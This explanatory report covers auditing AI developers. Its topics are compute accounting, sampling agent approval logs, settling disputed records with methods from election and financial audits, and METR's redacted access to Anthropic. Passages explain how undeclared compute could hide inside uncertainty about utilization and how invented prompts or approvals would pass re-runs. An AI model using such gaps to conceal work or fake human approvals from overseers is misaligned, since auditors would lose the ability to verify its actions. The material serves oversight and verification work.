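Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The developer may not have hidden anything. Training reuses a model's intermediate results, and recalculating them can be faster than fetching them from memory, so engineers often have the chips discard some results and recompute them later. *Model operations* count each calculation once, while *hardware operations* include the repeats.

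Both figures are correct under their own counting rules, so the auditor must know which figure the developer reported. An auditor who compares 10^25 model operations with 1.5 × 10^25 hardware operations would mistakenly suspect 5 × 10^24 undeclared operations, half as many as in the declared run.

Allowing for recomputation creates the opposite risk. If the auditor accepts 1.5 hardware operations for every model operation, a developer that recomputed nothing could secretly use the spare 5 × 10^24 operations. Baker and colleagues propose assuming a low ratio and requiring developers to stay within it. At the extreme, developers could not recompute anything, which would make training considerably less efficient. The problem is smaller when a model answers requests, because the chips then don't normally recompute anything.

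#### Independent estimates of the total

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to set the declared work against physical measurements, none of which they have built:

| Measurement | What the auditor must estimate | How secret work could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that the chips were active | The best efficiency achievable on the declared jobs | The jobs ran more efficiently than the auditor assumed |
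| Power draw, converted into hardware operations | Operations per unit of energy, and the amount of recomputation | The chips recomputed less than the auditor allowed |
| Patterns of power draw or data traffic over time | The pattern each declared job should produce | The developer fitted the same pattern into fewer hours |

The first method needs an estimate of *utilization*, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. Utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and keeps them active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 model operations needs 6.9 million chip-hours, which accounts for nearly all of the total. But if the developer secretly reached 50%, the run took only 5.6 million chip-hours,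 leaving enough for another 3 × 10^24 operations.

The uncertainty about utilization is much larger than the sampling error. Suppose the auditor draws 299 small pieces of the declared run, with probability proportional to the operations in each, and re-runs them. If all of them match, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the declared operations, or 10^23, are false. The error in utilization could hide 30 times as many. Re-running more pieces would do little to make the total more certain until the auditor had a better estimate of utilization.

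An auditor could instead assume a high utilization, which would let developers hide less work. If the auditor assumed 50% and an honest developer achieved 40%, 23% of its chip-hours would look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

An auditor can only estimate computing use from power meter readings, because the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and the temperature. The meters also have to be secure against tampering. To keep the margin of error small, the auditor might need a sensor on every chip.

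Billing records are easier to obtain. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud companies, which rent out chips, report each customer's computing twice a year. For each customer, the company would calculate

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

If the company can't measure utilization, it could combine the billed chip-hours with a standard assumption about utilization, or estimate utilization from power use. It would then add up each customer's jobs and check the sum against the total billed hours.

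When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills can serve as a second record of its chip use. A developer that owns its data centers has no such bills. Billed hours show how much chip time the customer paid for, not how much computing the chips did. A customer could also spread its work over several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies share information. They call the idea novel and rate its effectiveness as medium. The records all come from the cloud company, which could falsify them.

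Methods for checking total computing use are much less developed than tests of single responses. Researchers have run limited experiments on verifying training records, but a full comparison of declared work with measured chip use is still only a proposal. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research and development.

### What a matching re-run leaves open

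Running the model again on a logged prompt can't show that a customer sent that prompt. If a developer replaces a real prompt but keeps the real response, the response will probably no longer fit the prompt, and the test may expose the change. But if the developer invents a harmless prompt, runs the declared model on it and logs the result, that entry will pass every time. To catch it, the auditor would have to compare the log with separate records kept by customers or another party.

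Reproducing every logged response doesn't rule out unlogged work. The developer could have answered another million requests with a different model. Compute accounting could reveal this if the extra work used enough computing, but a small model answering a million short requests might use so little that it falls within the uncertainty about utilization.

For an agent, running the model again checks only what the model wrote. Suppose the auditor re-runs the model on the steps that led to entry 41,207, the approved email. In the logged context, a person approves the message, and the model responds with the same instruction to send it. This gives the auditor good evidence that the declared model would give that instruction in that context. But the approval was part of the model's input, so the result would be the same if the developer had made up the approval. The re-run also doesn't show whether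 the email was sent.

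## What can an audit conclude when the match between records and actions is disputed?

Suppose an auditor draws 299 entries from the approval log and confirms 296 of them. The other three are marked "approved", but the auditor and the developer can't agree on whether anyone approved those actions. If people did, the sample is clean and supports the usual upper bound of 1% on false approvals. If nobody did, the sample contains three errors and the total of 80,000 fails the test. The auditor needs a rule for disputed entries, which will depend partly on what the dispute is about.

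### Four kinds of dispute

| Dispute | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No record can be found | The log marks an email "approved", but the server's approval records for that hour have disappeared | A backup, or a confirmation that the approver kept |
| Two records could fit | The agent sent two emails to one address in the same minute, and only one had approval | An identifier that appears in both the log and the approval record |
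| The actor is unclear | The email came from an account that the agent shares with an employee | A record of which program sent it |
| The parties disagree about whether the action counts | A person clicked "confirm" in a chat window, and only the developer considers that an approval | A written rule that both sides accepted before the audit |

Better records could resolve the first three disputes in the table, but not a disagreement over whether a click counts, because both sides already accept that the click happened.

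Some disputes over matching don't affect the audit's conclusion. If two emails to the same address both had approval, the auditor doesn't need to know which log entry belongs to which email.

### Five states of evidence about an email

Zhao's teaching case considers one claim under five states of evidence. Under a firm's policy, a person must approve each attachment and its recipient before the firm's agent emails it outside the firm. The claim is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 met this policy.

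There are three possible verdicts on the March claim:

- *Supported* means that the evidence rules out unrecorded emails and shows that every email met the policy.
- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing permission, the server's log must be complete for the relevant period, since otherwise the permission might have existed and gone missing.
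- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor names the record that is lacking.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | The server logged an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment as in the agent's log | This email met the policy, but the claim also depends on all the others |
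| C | The gateway delivered an email after a click on "confirm", and the server's complete log has no permission for it | This email violated the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
| E | The gateway lists four emails and the agent's signed log lists three, with no permission on the server for the fourth | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

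The policy had already settled whether a click counts, which State C could otherwise have put in dispute. The one violation contradicts the March claim, no matter how many other emails had approval. Supporting the claim is much harder because it requires evidence about every email.

Zhao considers reporting a violation in State D an error, and recommends reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Zhao has not tested the method. Researchers could test it by deleting records from a complete set with known violations and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

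### Why the same records can't settle it

In State D, the surviving files are consistent with two histories. Either an employee approved the email and a storage migration destroyed the record, or nobody approved it. As in the proof of the coverage result, any rule based only on those files must give both histories the same verdict, so a verdict of "met the policy" or "violated the policy" would be wrong for one of them.

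Zhao states as a lemma that a sound rule must return "undecidable" if the same records fit one history in which a claim is true and another in which it is false.

The lemma also applies to a judge, a panel of experts or an AI model that reads the same files. They might say which history is more likely, but they would sometimes be wrong. Only another record can establish what happened. However, the parties can agree in advance how to treat an entry without evidence. They then need to determine only whether the developer can show that someone approved the email, and the surviving files are enough for that.

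An auditor can still confirm a total to within a tolerance when some entries are undecidable, because each one changes the total by at most one approval. A disputed email overstates the total by 0 or 1 if the log marks it "approved", and by 0 or −1 if the log marks it "not approved". An auditor testing only whether the total is too high can therefore count a disputed "not approved" entry as an overstatement of 0.

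### Three disputed entries among 299

The cautious approach is to count all three disputed approvals as overstatements. The 95% upper bound on the share of false approvals then rises from 1% to about 2.6%, or 2,600 entries. This exceeds the tolerance of 1,000, so the auditor can't confirm the total.

A larger sample might bring the bound back to 1%. If the auditor had planned the sample size from the start, this would take about 775 checks with no further disputes or errors. An auditor who extends the sample after seeing the disputes should use a sequential test, such as the series of bets, which takes about 1,015 checks with a stake of 0.5.

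Whether this works depends on how common disputes are. If 0.1% of the log is in dispute, an auditor who goes from 299 checks to 775 has a 62% chance of finding no more disputes. But three disputes in 299 checks is a rate of about 1%, and if that is the true rate across the log, the chance of finding no more is below 1%.

If 1% of all entries really can't be resolved, no sample size will restore the guarantee. Suppose the auditor checked the whole log, proved 99,000 entries correct, and could not resolve the other 1,000, all marked "approved". The true number of approvals could be anywhere from 79,000 to 80,000. The disputed entries alone could account for an error as large as the tolerance, and a single proven false approval would push the worst case past it. A test on any smaller sample would confirm the total at most about 5% of the time. A larger sample reduces sampling error but can't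 narrow the range from 79,000 to 80,000, which comes from missing evidence.

#### Dropping the disputed entries

Disputed entries are probably less likely to be true than the rest, because a false approval has no genuine record for the auditor to find. So it probably isn't safe to set the three entries aside, draw three others, and report 299 clean checks.

Suppose 2,000 approvals are false, twice the tolerance, and 1,800 of them are disputed because the developer has lost the evidence. An auditor who replaces every disputed entry has a 54% chance of getting 299 clean checks and confirming the wrong total, compared with 0.2% if the auditor counts disputed entries as false. Replacing disputed entries therefore also rewards a developer for losing records.

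Financial auditors may replace a sampled item only if the test doesn't apply to it. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530 Audit sampling* gives the example of an auditor who is looking for evidence that someone authorized each payment and draws a check that the company properly voided. A voided check needs no authorization, so the auditor draws another item. Lost documentation is different under the same guidance, because the test applies but the auditor can't carry it out.

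### Counting missing evidence at its worst

Under audit standards, an item that the auditor can't examine counts as a failure, but the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, lets auditors try a suitable alternative test first. For example, if an auditor can't use the planned test to check whether a customer owed money, they might look for the customer's later payment.

Under an older version of the PCAOB standard, an auditor can leave items unexamined if treating them all as wrong would not change the conclusion. An auditor who had planned 775 checks, allowing for up to three errors, could therefore confirm the total without resolving the three disputes.

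Election auditors have a proof that this kind of worst-case counting preserves the risk limit. They select ballots using a *manifest*, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each. In an example from *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, by Bañuelos and Stark, the auditors draw ballot 17,256, which should be the 142nd in the 89th container, but that container holds only 140 ballots.

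The rule is to replace the missing ballot with an imaginary one that weakens the evidence for the reported winner as much as possible. In a comparison audit, the imaginary ballot counts as a two-vote error in the winner's favor. In a polling audit, it counts as a vote for every loser at once, even if no valid ballot could do that.

To see why this is safe, suppose the two ballots missing from container 89 are in another container, which holds two more than the manifest lists. No random number can select those extra ballots. If someone moved them into the empty places, every ballot would have the correct chance of selection. The auditors don't know which votes those ballots contain, but no real vote could weaken the evidence more than the imaginary one does, so the chance of confirming a wrong outcome can't exceed the risk limit.

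According to Bañuelos and Stark, auditors need to apply this rule only to the missing ballots they happen to draw, but they need an upper bound on how many ballots voters cast. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots but there could be 23,000, the auditors draw numbers up to 23,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a worst-case ballot. Getting a reliable count can take a lot of work. Fuller and colleagues suggest starting with a rough but trusted estimate, for instance from weighing the ballots, and then hand counting a random selection of batches to test the voting machines' exact figures.

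The rule requires extra checking, or a full count if too many ballots are missing. It doesn't protect against altered or substituted ballots, because the auditors would find those in the right place. If the manifest lists more ballots than voters cast, Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation instead of a statistical correction, since someone may have stuffed the ballot box.

#### A gap of known size

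Sometimes an auditor knows the extent of the gap before drawing the sample. Suppose the server lost one hour of approval records, and the log has 400 entries marked "approved" for that hour. The auditor could leave those entries in the pool and count each one drawn as an overstatement. Even if the rest of the log were perfect, the auditor would then need about 1,200 checks for an 80% chance of confirming the total.

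It takes less checking to assume at the outset that all 400 disputed entries are false. That leaves a tolerance of 600 false entries among the other 99,600, and about 500 clean checks are enough. Counting disputes one at a time is more useful for gaps that the auditor discovers only during the audit.

### Records that match only as a group

Worst-case counting doesn't work if a large part of the log can't be matched entry by entry. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) considered it as a simple but pessimistic option for counties whose voting systems didn't record each ballot individually. Every ballot drawn from those counties would count as a two-vote error. Suppose 5,000 entries in the approval log have no individual match and 4,000 of them are marked "approved". The worst-case error would be 4,000, four times the tolerance.

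The auditor may still be able to draw any of those 5,000 emails and see whether a person approved it, without knowing which log entry belongs to it. *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) presents a method for this situation called ONEAudit. It gives every item in the group the group's average value, as in the substitute records in *MERGE*.

The method works because the net error is the total of the records minus the total of the true values. Replacing each record with the average of all the records leaves both totals unchanged, so the net error is the same.

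Stark's example is an election with 20,000 ballots, which Alice wins over Bob by 1,000 votes. Half the ballots came by mail and have individual records. The other half come from ten precincts with 1,000 ballots each, and Alice and Bob each won five of those precincts by the same score. A vote for Alice counts as +1 and a vote for Bob as −1. If a precinct reported 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, each of its ballots gets the value 0.8. With a 5% risk limit and correct results, the expected sample sizes are:

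| Records used for the precinct ballots | Ballots to check |
|---|---|
| An individual record for each ballot | 125 |
| Precinct totals, each split 990 to 10 | 170 |
| Precinct totals, each split 900 to 100 | 800 |
| None, with a polling audit of the whole election | 2,300 |

Lopsided precincts need fewer checks because the average is close to the truth for nearly every ballot. In a precinct that split 990 to 10 for Alice, the average is 0.98, so it is off by only 0.02 for each ballot for Alice. In an evenly split precinct, the average is 0, so it is off by a full vote for every ballot. Stark shows that the method is mathematically equivalent to a polling audit when only the total for the whole election is available.

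The number of checks also depends on the statistical test. For a 2022 election in Georgia, Stark estimated 1,380 checks with ONEAudit and 700 with a polling audit, and expected a better test to close that gap. In *Dice, but don't slice*, Spertus, Glazer and Stark (2025) reduced the expected number of checks by 70% to 85% in simulated elections by choosing stakes that suit these averaged records. In San Francisco's 2024 mayoral race, where about 216,000 of the 1.6 million ballot cards could be matched only in batches, these stakes cut the expected sample from about 200 cards to about 100.

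For the approval log with 5,000 unmatched entries, an auditor with a well-chosen stake would need roughly 750 checks on average if the totals are right. This is more than 299, but worst-case counting could never confirm the total. With ONEAudit, the auditor keeps the aggregate guarantee but loses part of the per-unit guarantee. The auditor can say whether a sampled email had approval, but not whether the log entry for that email is correct.

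ONEAudit can't help if nobody can tell whether the sampled email had approval. When some evidence is also missing, an auditor can combine ONEAudit with worst-case assumptions, as *MERGE* does for paper ballots mailed from remote voting locations. Auditors compare the ballots that have arrived with the group's average, and assign the worst possible value to any sampled ballot that hasn't arrived.

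### Can each side prove its case?

An employee might tell the auditor that she never approved a payment, although the log shows her click. If the developer's own interface recorded the click, neither she nor the developer can prove whether it's genuine.

Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, describe the same problem with machines that print a ballot after a voter makes choices on a touchscreen. They define two properties that a voting system needs:

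- A system is *contestable* if, whenever an undetected software error or change alters the outcome, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy.
- A system is *defensible* if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence of that, whatever malfunctions occurred.

Suppose a hacked machine changes 5% of the votes, one voter in ten checks the printed ballot carefully, and half of those who check would notice if their vote had been changed. One voter in 400 then has grounds to complain, but can't show anyone what they touched on the screen. If officials cancelled an election whenever one voter in 400 complained, a few liars could cancel any election, but ignoring the complaints would let the hackers succeed. Examining the machine might prove that someone hacked it, but can't prove that nobody did.

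Appel and colleagues conclude that most voters should mark paper ballots by hand. Officials can recount those marks in front of witnesses, but even this system is neither contestable nor defensible without secure storage and audits.

The closest equivalent for approvals might be a digital signature made on the employee's own device, with a key that the developer never holds. This would prevent the developer from inventing approvals and make it hard for the employee to deny those she gave. It would work only if unsigned approvals don't count under the rules. Otherwise, the developer could still point to an unsigned click, and the employee would have to prove that she didn't make it. Someone could also steal the key or trick her into signing.

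*Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020) considers both voters who claim to have cast a ballot that the authority didn't record and voters who deny casting one that it did. By the end of the election, the voter must have either a correctly recorded ballot or evidence that convinces others that the authority was dishonest. An honest authority must also be safe from false convictions. By the same standard, an employee should receive a copy of each approval recorded in her name in time to challenge it before the audit ends.

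A *dispute-free* voting system would prevent such disputes. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* lists as an open problem whether any voting system can settle every dispute from its own evidence.

### Who should bear the doubt

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information. There is a good case for placing it on the developer, which published the figure, decided which records to keep, and can usually improve them more easily than an auditor can reconstruct them. If missing evidence counted in the developer's favor, it would gain from keeping poor records. The risk limit also requires this approach, because the chance of confirming a wrong total can be far above 5% if the auditor counts disputed entries as correct.

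The case against it is that an honest developer may fail through no fault of its own. A cloud company could lose the approval server's log, or a hostile customer could deny approvals it gave. Keeping more records for longer also means storing more personal data. And if failing the audit brings a fine, the developer would have to prove its innocence, possibly without the records it needs.

A larger sample with an allowance for a few errors can make honest developers less likely to fail an audit. If 0.1% of entries are disputed and the rest are correct, an honest developer fails less than 1% of the time when the auditor checks 775 entries and allows three errors, compared with 26% when the auditor checks 299 and allows none.

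Much of the remaining conflict disappears if the auditor separates confirming a figure from accusing the developer of lying. The developer should have the burden of proof when it asks the auditor to confirm 80,000 approvals, and the accuser should have it when the question is whether the developer lied. For the sample of 299, the auditor would then report that it did not confirm the total, found no proven false approvals, and could not resolve three entries. Who lost the records could affect a penalty, but it shouldn't affect the statistics, because the total is just as uncertain whether the cause was fraud or a failed disk.

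Lost records still need their own penalty. If a proven false approval leads to a fine but a missing record only leaves the total unconfirmed, a developer that knows an approval is false would do better to lose the record.

### Rules and fallbacks

The auditor and the developer can avoid many disputes by agreeing on rules before the sample is drawn. They need to decide what counts as an approval, which evidence is good enough, how to choose between two possible matches, and how long the developer has to find a missing record. They should settle this early because once the sample is known, each side can see which rule would help it. The rules also restrain the auditor, who could otherwise fail an honest developer by calling every awkward entry disputed.

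An arbiter whom both sides accept can decide cases that the rules don't cover, such as whether "fine, go ahead" in a chat approves one email or the whole batch. Ideally, the arbiter wouldn't know how the log marks the entry or how close the total is to passing. Arbiters make mistakes like any other checker, and they can't help when the evidence is gone, because of Zhao's lemma.

The developer can also restate its figure. If it knows the records for 400 approvals have disappeared, it could report 79,600 approvals and list the 400 separately as unverified. The auditor then tests 79,600 with the full tolerance, and 299 clean checks are enough again. The developer has to do this for every affected entry before the auditor draws the sample. Withdrawing only the three disputed entries in the sample may leave a thousand more like them in the rest of the log.

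If the auditor can examine every action but can't match actions to log entries, even in groups, they can still run a polling audit, which takes about 9,200 checks. Fuller and colleagues note that polling draws ballots the same way as their comparison method, so officials can choose between the two once they know the margin. An auditor of AI logs could similarly inspect the identifiers first and choose a method before checking any approvals.

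Trying a comparison audit first and a poll only if the comparison fails would give a wrong total two chances to pass. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor could set a risk limit of 2.5% for each. However, a poll doesn't make up for missing evidence. If nobody can tell whether 1% of the actions were approved by a person, those actions will be in dispute whether the auditor finds them through the log or the gateway.

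## What access do auditors of AI developers have?

To audit the approval log, an auditor needs a full list of the actions, the right to draw the sample, the evidence behind each selected action, and the freedom to report the result. No outside reviewer of a leading AI company seems to have had all of these by the end of 2026. Some reviewers have seen a lot of confidential data, but much of it was figures the company had compiled itself.

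### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

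Anthropic gave METR much more data than companies normally reveal. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing used for training, headcount, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

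The list doesn't include a random sample of the records behind these figures, such as the individual test runs behind a benchmark score. It includes sample tasks from the benchmarks but doesn't show who chose them. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), so it couldn't re-run the tests itself.

A random sample could have checked some of METR's inputs, but not its main conclusion. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An auditor who verified every test run would still face that range, because the estimate depends on the choice of method and can't be calculated by adding up log entries.

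Sampling would have suited another figure much better, the split of Anthropic's computing between safety research and making models more capable. METR had planned to check this split, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

If a developer reports that 10% of its computing went to safety, an auditor could draw 299 jobs, with probability proportional to the computing each one used, and check each job's label against its actual purpose. If every label were right, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the computing was mislabeled, so safety's true share would be at least 9%. The auditor would need a complete list of jobs and a rule for classifying work that serves both safety and other purposes, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably.

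#### Just under two

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public and a private version. According to the public version, the speedup from AI was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. He also reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

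The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

This discrepancy could be found without sampling, by comparing the published statement with the internal version. Like counting the approval marks, that comparison is quick, but outsiders couldn't make it because they had only the published statement.

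### Redactions and hedged conclusions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

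As a result, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to fit it together. Another expert with the same files might have reached a different conclusion.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Their subjective estimate was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. They saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but they weren't confident, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more detailed information.

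These ranges are based on expert judgment, whereas the 5% risk limit in an audit of the approval log follows from how the auditor draws the sample.

### Who may look, and who may publish

The terms of access vary between reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. Apart from exceptions that the report identifies, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

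In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the November assessment, which had begun much earlier.

Anthropic is also setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds the employee-level access.

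The table compares METR's two arrangements with what a sampling audit needs:

| Requirement | November assessment | Employee-level access |
|---|---|---|
| A full list of units | Mostly compiled metrics and analyses | Internal systems, but no customer data |
| The right to draw the sample | Anthropic could decline requests | No published terms for drawing samples |
| Evidence behind each unit | Internal data and interviews | Whatever Anthropic's risk teams can see, with some exclusions |
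| Freedom to report | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public |

Employee-level access comes closer to what an auditor needs. For example, the six METR employees might be able to sample the logs of Anthropic's own agents. But they would be using Anthropic's systems to look at Anthropic's records, so they would still need records from a second writer to find actions that the logs omit.

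### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal covers a company's public products, internal use of AI, information security and process for making safety decisions.

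Level 1 (AAL-1) resembles the outside testing that companies already arrange, in which testers have limited access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Each higher level provides more confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

An auditor checking the total of 80,000 approvals at the lowest level might examine whatever entries and approval records the developer provided. That could expose careless bookkeeping, but probably not a well-prepared fraud. At the highest level, the auditor would presumably need a committed log, a sample whose selection nobody can influence, and independent records of both the emails and the approvals, all maintained throughout the year.

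Reviewers have so far mostly relied on the developer's good faith. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. METR said afterward that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

### What the rules require

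Illinois has the strictest audit rule of any US state. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires annual independent audits from 2028. The rule applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

These audits mainly check compliance. Each developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor evaluates whether the developer follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The developer then publishes a summary.

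An auditor would check a reported figure only if compliance depended on it. If a developer promised in its framework that a person would approve every external action by its agents, the auditor would presumably have to test the approval log. The law doesn't seem to specify how. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, but no sampling method. Unless regulators or professional bodies set a standard before 2028, an auditor could apparently satisfy the law with a random sample of 299 entries or with a few chosen by the developer.

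The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A false approval total could violate that rule if the developer cited it as a safety measure, but the law doesn't require anyone to check the total. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, but they must keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

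Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let people monitor how the system works. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

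Article 12 could give an auditor a sampling frame, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and many of the agents in this kind of audit wouldn't count as high-risk. The article also doesn't require an independent copy of the log or cover totals. Another article generally requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. A company that kept them for only six months could have deleted January's entries before an annual audit began in December.

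Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) have also signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An evaluation can examine how dangerous a model is without checking any figure the company has published. The companies' industry body, Frontier Model Forum (2025), makes a similar distinction in its guidance on outside assessments, which leaves out broader auditing practices and regulatory compliance. It describes these assessments as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement.

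| Rule | Must an outsider check? | Does it cover reported figures? | Does it set a sampling method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Only where compliance depends on them | None in the bill summary |
| California SB 53 | No | It bans false statements about catastrophic risk | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not specifically | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Not under this article | No, it covers logs | No |
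| White House agreement | Yes, through voluntary evaluations | Not as reported | None reported |

### Standards that financial auditors follow

Illinois could borrow sampling standards from accounting. American auditors of listed companies follow the PCAOB's AS 2315, and auditors in many other countries follow ISA 530. Both are looser than a risk-limiting audit. They set no fixed sample size and allow statistical sampling without requiring it, so an auditor may rely on professional judgment to choose a sample and interpret the result.

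Some of the rules in ISA 530, the auditing standard on sampling, would suit the approval log without much change. Every unit in the population must have a chance of selection, so a developer couldn't restrict the auditor to a convenient part of the log. The auditor must also investigate the cause of each error, and may dismiss one as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances and with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest of the population.

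Neither standard-setter appears to have adapted its standard to AI developers' logs. Karamuk and colleagues' sampling software applies one of the same rules by counting a missing item as a failure. A fuller adaptation would need definitions of an action, an approval and a duplicate, and a rule for which records count as independent.

Financial audits also suggest how the public might rely on reports with redactions. Shareholders never see the auditor's working papers, so they too rely on the auditor's judgment. But if a company withholds important evidence, the auditor can qualify its opinion or decline to give one, which can harm the company. PCAOB inspectors examine some of the auditor's files. METR can warn readers about missing evidence, but no comparable inspector checks whether it interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

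### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor, who may therefore hesitate to upset a client. METR avoids part of this problem because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies give METR access and free tokens. METR also needs their consent to return for further assessments. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. METR also disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

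Anthropic's evaluators must be independent of the company, so they can't own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic chooses them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives its top grade for independence only to auditors appointed and paid by someone other than the company they audit, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic doesn't meet that standard.

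A public random draw would keep a friendly auditor from picking easy entries, but the auditor could still judge the drawn entries too leniently. A second auditor could recheck the same 299 entries at little cost if the developer granted access.

### Trade secrets and user privacy

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

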